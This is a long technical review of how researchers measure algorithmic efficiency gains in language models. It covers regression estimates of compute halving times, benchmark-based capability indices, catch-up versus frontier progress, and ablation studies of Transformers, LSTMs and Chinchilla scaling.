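The estimate is also sensitive to how training data is counted. The main analysis uses the number of tokens in the dataset, even though some early researchers trained on the same text hundreds of times. The alternatives are to count every token processed, or to give repeated tokens less weight because the model learns less from them. Where a paper did not report the number of passes through the data, Ho and colleagues either excluded the model or assumed a single pass.

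| How training data is counted | Median, first version | Median, NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the dataset | 8.4 months | 6.1 months |
| Tokens processed, unknown cases dropped | 3.5 months | 3.0 months |
| Tokens processed, one pass assumed | 9.1 months | 1.7 months |
| Repeats given less weight, unknown cases dropped | 5.7 months | 3.4 months |
| Repeats given less weight, one pass assumed | 9.2 months | 5.8 months |

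In the third row, the revision changed the estimate from 2.5× a year to more than 100×, but the interval around the revised figure is so wide that it is not statistically distinguishable from no progress. Ho and colleagues give good reasons to distrust a count that gives the thousandth pass over the data the same weight as the first. Giving repeats less weight is more defensible, but the estimate is still either 11× or 4× a year, depending on how missing values are treated.

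A cruder check gives slower progress. Ho and colleagues looked for published models that matched the perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of an older one and compared their training compute directly, without a scaling law. The halving time was 11.7 months for models at the level of Megatron-LM, from 2019, and 16.6 months for those at the level of ALiBi, a later model. These are gains of 2.0× and 1.7× a year. Both halving times lie within the pooled interval but well above its median. The researchers do not rely on this method, because few later models match any given target and the result depends on the target chosen.

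### The 22,000-fold gain and the role of compute

The study is best known for a much larger estimate, a gain of about 22,000× from 2014 to 2023. This assumes that compute requirements halve every 7.5 months, or 14.4 times in nine years. Over that period, small differences in the halving time change the result greatly. The preferred formula's 6.1 months would give about 210,000×, while the 16.6 months from the direct comparison would give about 90×. The ends of the pooled 90% interval give 28× and more than 10¹⁹×.

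Ho and colleagues call the 22,000× figure a naive extrapolation. They never observed a saving of even 10,000× between any two models in their dataset, partly because nobody trained the early designs with the enormous amounts of compute they would need to match recent models. They also warn that the figure is not good evidence that modern methods could make an extremely small model perform like a much larger one. When Gundlach and colleagues later tested individual innovations, they could account for a gain of less than 100× at small scales.

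Physical training compute grew even faster. Ho and colleagues estimate that it has increased about a million-fold since 2014, which implies that effective compute grew 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 58% of that growth. The million is rounded up generously, since doubling every six months for nine years gives about 260,000, but using the smaller figure lowers the share only to 56%.

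Ho and colleagues use a Shapley analysis to divide the credit for lower perplexity, not for the growth in effective compute. They attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets and the remaining 5% to 40% to better algorithms. In the NeurIPS version, algorithms account for 22% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network (an older design that reads text one token at a time) and Gopher in 2021, but only 7% between an early Transformer in 2018 and GPT-3. The researchers describe these shares as illustrative because they rest on single best estimates of uncertain coefficients.

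The share attributed to algorithms can fall even if algorithmic progress does not slow, because developers may have increased their spending on compute faster. To check whether progress slowed, Ho and colleagues allowed the rate of algorithmic progress to change at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. The estimated rate was higher after the break in every case, but usually only slightly, and only the 2017 break made a large difference. They acknowledge that the dataset is too small to detect a modest change in either direction.

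Ho and colleagues also estimated the Transformer's contribution by adding a term for it to the formula. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimated compute-equivalent gain was 9.6× (90% interval 4.3× to 34.5×), or about two years of progress at the average rate. The comparison did not control for how much preceding text each model could use, and Transformers may have a larger advantage on long passages. Ho and colleagues consider experiments better than this kind of regression for measuring a single innovation.

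### Separating time from compute

The method's most serious weakness is that newer models usually also used more compute. Suppose loss falls by about 10% a year while every developer quadruples training compute each year. The share of the fall that a researcher attributes to compute rather than better methods depends on the scaling exponent, which determines how quickly loss falls as compute grows.

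| Assumed exponent | Yearly fall in loss from compute | Yearly fall in loss from better methods | Implied efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9% | 3.1% | 1.8× a year |
| 0.04 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 3.0× a year |
| 0.03 | 4.2% | 5.8% | 7.0× a year |

The percentages are differences in logarithms, so that they add up to 10%. All three rows fit the data perfectly. A lower exponent attributes more of the improvement to better methods, and also makes each percentage point of that improvement equivalent to more compute.

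In a real dataset, models from the same year differ in size, which helps in estimating the exponent. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that most of their models fall in a range of compute where the exponents of Kaplan and colleagues are hard to distinguish from those of Hoffmann and colleagues. They also list as a limitation that better algorithms and larger training runs arrived at the same time. In the first version, neither of the two yearly coefficients was statistically significant by itself. When one was higher in a resample, the other tended to be lower, so only their combined effect was reasonably well determined.

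Comparing models from the same year can introduce a different bias. If the developers with the largest budgets also have the best methods, the formula will attribute some of the benefit of those methods to compute, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress will be too low. The estimate will be too high if researchers with small budgets have the better methods, perhaps because they have to economise. A larger dataset would not remove this bias, because published tables do not record the quality of a method separately from its results.

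### One rate for every scale

The augmented scaling law multiplies effective parameters and data by the same factor regardless of model size. Ho and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. Older designs such as recurrent networks can be more efficient than Transformers at small scales, and some techniques may stop working as models grow.

In the NeurIPS version, a formula that gives Transformers their own exponents, so that their advantage can change with scale, had a slightly lower prediction error than the preferred formula (0.044 against 0.047). Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the exponents change gradually over time, and found that these changes contributed little. Still, the regression fits about equally well with and without a scale-dependent advantage, so it cannot show that the same yearly rate of progress applies to a small academic model and a frontier one.

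### Noisy scores

Published scores are not fully comparable, because differences in training data or testing can change them much more than a year of algorithmic progress does. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowered perplexity by about 10%. In one case they cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a model's training mix lowered its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59, equivalent to nearly four years of progress at that rate. In another, splitting words into smaller tokens lowered an older model's perplexity by about 30%.

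Ho and colleagues argue that such changes mostly add noise, because testing practices could not plausibly have improved enough to lower perplexity by 10% every year. That is a reasonable defence of a long-run average, but a one-time change can still distort the estimate if it coincides with a shift in methods. They expect that the move to smaller tokens exaggerated progress around the time of the first GPT model. Models also became able to use longer passages of preceding text, which by their rough calculation lowered loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. Researchers can treat that as a distortion or as part of the progress, depending on what they want to measure.

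To test one source of inconsistency, they repeated the analysis on only the roughly 85% of models whose training data included the benchmark's own training text. The halving time was 5.7 months (90% interval 1.7 to 12.6 months), close to the 6.1 months of the main analysis. This check does not address a more basic limit, since all three benchmarks measure only how well a model predicts text. Later studies instead combined scores from many benchmarks, including tests of reasoning and problem-solving.

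## Estimates from the benchmark scores of released models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly estimated efficiency from benchmark scores, partly because of post-training. Post-training can greatly raise a model's score on a mathematics exam without making it better at predicting Wikipedia articles. A rate of progress based on loss therefore misses much of what developers have improved since 2023.

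A single benchmark doesn't stay informative long enough to replace loss as a measure of model performance. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near 100% and the test no longer separates them. A test that is too hard doesn't separate models either. The first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

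### One scale for models and benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts many benchmarks on one scale. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks because the overlaps link easy benchmarks to hard ones. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B and a newer one has scores on B and C, their results on B make it possible to compare A with C.

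The researchers assumed that each score follows an S-shaped curve:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page, which describes the current version of the scale, compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

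| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Only differences in capability matter in this formula, so the researchers set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best available models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

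The formula predicted most scores well on benchmarks with plenty of data, but a single number cannot describe everything a model does. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, scored higher than predicted on a software engineering benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involves images.

### From capability to training compute

The fit does not use release dates or training compute. The researchers brought those in afterwards, with a second formula:

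C = k × ln F + b

F is the training compute, k is the capability gained when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and b is the quality of the methods. As methods improve, b rises and a developer needs less compute to reach the same capability.

To estimate k, the researchers used Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families. Models within a family share their algorithms and data, so differences in capability should come mainly from compute. This avoids a weakness of the earlier regressions, in which newer models had both better methods and more compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability.

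They then calculated b for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The yearly efficiency gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×. But each family contains only four models, and the three families give very different answers:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× a year | 2× to 10× |
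| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× a year | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× a year | 7× to 50× |

The paper's overall range of 1× to 50× runs from the lowest end of these intervals to the highest. Using only the two older families would give a range of 4× to 5×. The researchers were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

Later scores from Epoch AI show how little evidence supports such a slope. On Epoch's current scale, Llama 3.1's score rises 10 points between the models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, but only 3.5 points between those with 70 billion and 405 billion. The 90% intervals for the two smaller models, 104 to 121 and 120 to 127, overlap slightly.

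The researchers tried to exclude distilled models but could not do so reliably, because companies often don't disclose whether they used distillation. Even OpenAI's o3, a leading model when it came out, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. But excluding distilled models made little difference. The estimate was 5× a year when they were included and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was added as a fourth family.

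### Other calculations from the same scores

The choice of method mattered more. The paper's appendix reports several alternatives:

| Method | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from three families, most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| k from three families, models with the highest b | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| k from all models, models with the highest b | 3.5× | 2.6× to 4.8× |
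| Regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Direct comparison of similar models | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× |

Estimating k from all the models makes the estimated rate too low, because fitting a single line through them attributes the benefits of better methods to compute. In the regression that includes the release date, it is hard to separate the effects of compute and better methods, just as it was in the earlier regressions on loss.

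The direct comparison does not require a value for k. The researchers sorted models into overlapping bands of capability, each 0.3 units wide. In each band, they drew a line through the earliest model and each later one that used less compute than any before it. The ten bands gave yearly efficiency gains of 2×, 2×, 3×, 5×, 10×, 10×, 20×, 40×, 300× and 400×. The researchers considered this method unreliable and used it only as a check.

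Comparing models from different companies can greatly overstate algorithmic progress. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. The difference arose because the two companies chose to use different amounts of compute. Treating it as a month of algorithmic progress would imply an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 240 million, times per year.

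A single yearly rate may also hide a change within the period. The capability scores suggest that progress at the frontier sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This evidence is at most suggestive, because the test used to detect a speed-up also found one in 38% of simulations that had none.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes an updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns that values are meaningful only relative to one another. Those two models are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, so the paper's k implies that ten times the training compute adds about nine ECI points.

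The original method looked for the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched the scores. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, say the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The new method begins with a wide range of possible values and weights each combination by how well it predicts the recorded scores. A model's ECI is the average of the resulting distribution, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Each benchmark also has its own noise level, so erratic benchmarks have less influence.

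The new method models scores with a distribution that cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces a perfect score with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. The calculation uses the logarithm of the share of points a model missed, which is −6.9 at 99.9% but −9.2 at 99.99%, so a tiny change in the replacement value can affect the fit.

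The 6× estimate predates the Bayesian version. Better accounting for the uncertainty in each model's score would help estimate k, but it would not add model families or show how much compute a company used.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

"Algorithmic progress" can refer to two quantities. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability level that a model has already reached. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better methods, in the highest capability that developers can reach with a given amount of compute.

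Researchers can measure catch-up progress from release dates, scores and compute estimates. To measure frontier progress, they need a counterfactual, such as what the best developer of 2023 would have achieved with the compute budget of 2025. Nobody ran that experiment, so they have to extrapolate from smaller models, as the Rosetta Stone paper did with k.

Catch-up progress may well be faster than frontier progress. Once a strong model exists, other developers can train on its outputs, copy its published methods, or work knowing that the goal is achievable, and the first developer has none of these advantages. Catch-up progress matters most for how soon a capability spreads to developers with smaller budgets. Forecasts of how far AI could advance without more computing power should use the rate of frontier progress.

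### The estimate of 16× to 60× a year

MIRI's paper, by Aaron Scher, measures catch-up progress directly for models released from 2023 to 2025. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index averages ten benchmarks. For each score level, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through their compute over time.

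| Score to reach | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in compute | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 9× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 6× | 0 |

The median is 16×. The 60× in the paper's title is rounded from 57×, which Scher calculated from a weighted average of the logarithms, choosing the weights by judgement. The level of 45 has 12% of the weight but contributes 30% of that average. Without it, the result would be about 25×.

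As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B surpassed it with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an elevenfold saving, equivalent to 46× a year. But the newer model reasons before answering and wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Part of the saving in training was therefore offset by a higher cost of use. Scher considered this a minor concern because the absolute cost of running a model on one task is usually small.

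Other features of the method also raise the estimated rate. Developers of newer models have had more opportunity to train them for the benchmarks, and the index includes tasks, such as using software tools, that few developers trained for in 2023. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" checked for benchmark optimization by comparing models' results on tests that leading companies report with their results on tests that the companies don't report. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported tests, equivalent to about eleven weeks of progress, but the difference could have been due to chance.

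Scher was more cautious overall than his title suggests. He expected catch-up progress of about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

### The dispute over Llama 3.1 and Grok 3

A critic objected that two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the result. Both had a reputation for using huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. If such a model is the first to reach a level, the next competent developer will match it with far less compute, and the line will fall steeply. The critic suggested separate rates for catching up with Meta or xAI and for catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

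Scher replied by removing both models and repeating the analysis. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. Llama 3.1-405B had set a record at only one score level, and even there it was not the most influential model. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but pointed out that removing what was probably one important data point, Grok 3, had still moved the average considerably.

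Grok 3 was the first model in the dataset to reach a score of 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less estimated compute. OpenAI's o1 had reached it before either model, but Scher left o1 out for lack of a usable compute estimate. If o1 used less than Grok 3, as seems plausible, the line should have started lower and fallen more slowly.

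Scher also recalculated the rate at each level after removing each record-setting model in turn. At eight of the nine levels that counted towards the average, no single removal brought the rate below about 8× a year. At the remaining level, a score of 10, the rate ranged from 1.2× to 10 million× a year, depending on which of its three models he removed. The evidence for catch-up faster than 3× a year is therefore much stronger than the evidence for 60×.

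Scher and the critic ended up with similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, scored 66 after training with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentyfold reduction. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³, about a thirteenfold reduction, but thought that this kind of measurement exaggerates real algorithmic progress.

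### Errors in estimated training compute

All these estimates require figures for training compute, which many companies do not disclose. Developers of open models often publish the number of parameters and training tokens, which is enough to estimate compute reasonably well. For closed models, outsiders have to infer it from other evidence. Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each figure in its database, and the labels correspond to 90% intervals, according to its *Changelog*.

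An error in compute estimates has little effect on the measured rate of progress if it stays the same over time. If outsiders overestimate every model's compute threefold, the ratio between an old model's compute and a new one's is still correct. But if they estimate the models of 2023 correctly and overestimate those of 2025 threefold, the yearly gain will be too low by a factor of √3, and a true rate of 10× will look like about 6×. Anthropic said in December 2026 that public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. If those overestimates have grown over time, the measured yearly gain is probably too low.

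Random errors have the opposite effect on Scher's method. It uses the lowest compute at each level, so it tends to pick models whose compute was underestimated. Early versions of his analysis gave about 200× a year, largely because of wrong database entries for two small models. He corrected those entries, but less obvious errors may remain. With only the most confident compute estimates, the weighted average was 47× and the median 13×.

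A more recent pair of models shows how much the estimated rate depends on assumptions about training compute. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, has almost the same ECI as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released six and a half months earlier. Like Qwen3-30B-A3B, the newer Qwen model uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. If Alibaba trained it with the same compute as Qwen3-30B-A3B, it took about a fifth of the compute of DeepSeek's model, a saving of 19× a year. If Alibaba used twice as much, the rate is only 5× a year.

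Estimates based on frontier progress have the same problem. Epoch AI found that the ECI of the best models has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If each tenfold increase in compute adds nine points, effective compute would have to grow about 33-fold a year to produce that rise. Better methods would account for a yearly gain of about 7× if companies increased their physical training compute fivefold each year, and about 16× if they only doubled it.

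### Estimates from 2026

Researchers publishing in 2026 have not settled on a new rate. Tadepalli, for example, pools earlier estimates in an October paper instead of making a new measurement.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the effects of compute, release date and developer on scores in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. It relies mainly on open models, for which the researchers collected training-token counts by hand. It finds that greater scale was the largest driver of progress at the frontier. The paper excludes reasoning models because their inference compute is unknown, so it is useful for studying the period before they appeared but cannot be used to test whether efficiency has improved faster since.

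Developers have also begun to publish such measures for their own models. *InfiX-V1* (2026) assumes that each benchmark point takes more compute to gain as a model approaches a perfect score. In its formula, the compute needed to reach a score S is proportional to (1 − S)^(−1/α), with a multiplier that depends on the training recipe. By this measure, InfiX-V1's base model is about eight times as efficient as the next best. That figure compares developers and doesn't measure progress over time. It also depends on a value of α fitted across models with different recipes. Like estimating k from all models, this risks confusing the effect of more compute with that of better methods.

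*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a uniformly fast rate. It uses about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that developers typically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. The paper fits this boundary to earlier models and tests it on later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models within the boundary differed from the prediction by less than 2%, but in mathematical reasoning the boundary kept advancing.

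If the compute needed for every skill were falling 16-fold a year, later models should have crossed the old boundaries on most benchmarks. The test could miss some of this progress, because only a small share of models should lie above such a boundary, and a shift among the very best would barely change the total. Still, the contrast with mathematics suggests that the measured rate depends heavily on which skills a capability index includes.

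## Experiments that switch innovations on and off

Comparing released models can show how quickly the compute needed for a result has fallen, but not which innovations were responsible, because two models released a year apart usually differ in design, optimizer, training text and size. To isolate a single innovation, researchers run an ablation, in which they train two models that differ only in that innovation. They calculate its compute-equivalent gain from the compute each model needs to reach the same loss.

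An ablation avoids the main weakness of the statistical studies, because the researcher decides what differs between the two models. But testing many components with several settings each takes dozens of training runs, so researchers outside the largest companies can usually afford to do it only with small models.

Gundlach and colleagues used ablations to look for the source of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated from published results. Their final experiments took three days on eight chips. They released the paper in November 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

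### Small gains in a small Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP by the usual approximation. They replaced its components with older alternatives, adjusted the learning rate each time, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. These are very weak models, since a loss of 5.3 is equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of one in 200.

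| Newer component | Older alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer, which keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range | Normalization after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter | SGD, which uses one step size for all | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, which represents the distance between tokens | Sinusoidal encoding, which represents each token's absolute position | 1.44× |
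| SwiGLU, a mathematical function used inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization formula | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Cosine schedule for lowering the learning rate | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05× |

Multiplying these separate gains overstates their combined effect. The researchers built a "Retro" Transformer that combined the older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The product of the separate gains implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Removing one component from a well-matched set does more damage than that component contributed to progress. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the original Model T.

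The size of the shortfall is uncertain, however. The 1.33× comes from lines fitted to models of several sizes, while comparing individual training curves gives 2.7×.

The results also depend on how carefully researchers tune the older method. SGD performed very badly when each training step used more than 128 text samples, but with smaller batches and different settings it came within 1.67× of AdamW. Gundlach and colleagues found that papers introducing a method generally report larger gains for it than later comparisons do, and poorly tuned baselines are one possible reason.

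The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main type of language model before the Transformer. The researchers relied on other papers for innovations that were impractical to test at this scale. They credited mixture-of-experts designs with a gain of about 2×. They also cited a finding that an inefficient tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, can add 68% to training costs, but they left this out of their total. They estimated a gain of less than 10× from the innovations they tested and less than another 10× from the rest. The combined gain is therefore less than 100×, which is smaller than the earlier 22,000× by a factor of at least 220.

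### How a gain can grow without a new invention

A gain measured at one scale need not hold at another. Suppose that an old and a new method have the same loss when each uses an amount of compute C₀. With more compute, the part of the loss above the unavoidable minimum shrinks in proportion to (C/C₀)^−0.05 under the old method and (C/C₀)^−0.07 under the new one. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs an amount C_old for which:

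(C_old/C₀)^−0.05 = (C/C₀)^−0.07

Solving this gives C_old/C₀ = (C/C₀)^1.4. The compute-equivalent gain is C_old divided by C:

Gain = (C/C₀)^0.4

| Compute used by the new method | Remaining excess loss, old method | Remaining excess loss, new method | Compute the old method needs to match the new | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₀ | 100% | 100% | C₀ | 1× |
| 1,000 C₀ | 71% | 62% | 16,000 C₀ | 16× |
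| 1,000,000 C₀ | 50% | 38% | 250,000,000 C₀ | 250× |

The gain grows from the first row to the last because developers apply the same method at a larger scale, not because they invent anything new. A method whose gain grows with scale is a scale-dependent innovation.

The gain also depends on which method's compute the researcher fixes. The last row shows how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one at a million C₀. If the old method has a million C₀ instead, the new one matches it with about 19,000 C₀, a gain of only 52×.

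### From LSTMs to Transformers

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time. After each token, it updates a fixed-size memory, using learned "gates" that control what to keep and what to overwrite. Any earlier information it uses later has to fit in that memory. A Transformer keeps all the earlier tokens in a passage available, and its attention layers calculate how relevant each one is to the current token. It can also process a whole training passage in parallel, which makes better use of modern chips, but FLOP counts don't capture that advantage.

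Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. They subtracted an estimated minimum loss of 1.9 and measured how the remainder fell as compute increased. The remainder was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for modern Transformers. By the derivation above, the Transformer's advantage grows as compute to the power 0.39, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. In the paper's first version, the advantage rose from 6.3× to 26× as the loss fell from 5.3 to 4.4.

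The Retro Transformer's exponent was −0.089, close to the modern version's, so the researchers treat the post-2017 components they tested as scale-independent. This is an approximation, since a difference of 0.004 in the exponent would still roughly double the gain over seven orders of magnitude of compute.

Some independent evidence supports the difference between LSTMs and Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found that Transformers also improve faster with scale in speech models. They also cite researchers who found little difference between other network designs.

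The biggest doubt is whether the LSTMs were well tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning at every size might improve the LSTMs' scaling. However, they trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which may understate the Transformer's advantage on longer texts.

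### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

The second scale-dependent innovation is a better way to divide compute between parameters and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, concluded in 2022 that developers should increase model size and training text at about the same rate. Later researchers traced the error in the earlier rule partly to the small models Kaplan and colleagues studied and partly to how they counted parameters.

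Gundlach and colleagues did not train models to measure this gain. They assumed that the Hoffmann scaling law is correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the Kaplan rule. Their formulas give:

| Training compute | Kaplan: parameters and tokens | Chinchilla: parameters and tokens | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.7 million, 960 million | 10 million, 170 million | 2.6× |
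| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 270 million, 6.2 billion | 230 million, 7.3 billion | 1.0× |
| 10²² FLOP | 41 billion, 40 billion | 5.2 billion, 320 billion | 3.4× |
| 10²³ FLOP | 220 billion, 75 billion | 15 billion, 1.1 trillion | 7.3× |

The two rules agree at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the mistake cost little there. It became expensive only when developers built much larger models.

Developers did not follow the Kaplan rule exactly. DeepMind trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens, whereas the rule called for about 115 billion at the same compute. By the Hoffmann formula, a better split between model size and data would have cut the compute Gopher needed by a factor of about 4, compared with 13 if DeepMind had followed the rule. Assuming that DeepMind followed it therefore greatly exaggerates the gain. Gundlach suspects that other old models wasted more compute than the rule implies. OpenAI, for example, probably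 trained GPT-2 on the same text many times.

### Reconstructing the gain up to 2023

To estimate the total gain, Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute of leading models in 2023, roughly 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan scaling | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
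| All other innovations included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The version that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML gave a higher total gain (6,930×) but almost the same share.

The remaining difference from 22,000× is a factor of 6.5, which could reflect better training data, better tokenizers or many small innovations that nobody tested. The two totals are also less close than they look, because they cover different periods. The 22,000× figure covers the nine years from 2014 to 2023, or 3.0× a year. The reconstruction's 3,360× covers the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, or only 2.1× a year.

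The estimated total is very sensitive to the slopes. When the researchers varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year. The two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain throughout that range. The lines' close fit to the measured points does not show that they stay straight as compute grows another 100,000-fold.

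The figure for mixture-of-experts models may be too low. A commenter on the announcement of *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* pointed to experiments suggesting a gain of 3× when a model uses one in eight of its experts at a time, and 6× when it uses one in 32. To get these gains, developers must also train on more text per active parameter, a step many comparisons leave out.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two other papers in which the gain grows with compute, but they disagree about its size. One estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at only 10²⁰. Using 7× instead of 2× would raise the reconstructed total to about 12,000× and add a third scale-dependent innovation, which would strengthen the paper's main argument.

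### Why the rate depends on the reference algorithm

If a gain grows with compute, the rate of progress depends on which algorithm a researcher uses as the reference. In the earlier example, the new method's gain over the old one was (C/C₀)^0.4. Gundlach and colleagues use Epoch AI's data to estimate that training compute grows 4.2-fold each year. At that rate, the gain over the old method grows by 4.2^0.4, or about 1.8× a year. A researcher who compared the same models with the new method instead would find no progress.

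Gundlach and colleagues show how the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline, using a series of modern mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. Relative to LSTMs, the measured efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year. Relative to a modern Transformer without experts, it stays at 2×, so the growth rate is zero. So a steady rate measured against an old algorithm is not evidence that researchers are still improving on the current one.

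Efficiency progress is slower when compute is held fixed. In the paper's first version, the reconstructed gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400× for models that grew with the frontier, but 155× for models trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout. Forethought converts these into doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. Most of the smaller gain still comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach's analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun, is a small-scale cross-check. The contest keeps model size and training data roughly fixed, though the analysis did not retrain historical models. Its result of 1.61× a year is almost identical to the 1.58× that Gundlach gets by spreading the 155× gain over 2012 to 2023.

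The agreement is weaker than it looks. The 155× includes the switch to Transformers, while the speedrun started with a Transformer. From 2019 to 2023, the period both cover, the ablation results imply a total gain of 2.85× and the speedrun rate implies 6.8×. Gundlach calls the near-match suspiciously close, and suggests that some speedrun methods don't work on larger models and that the ablations probably missed some innovations.

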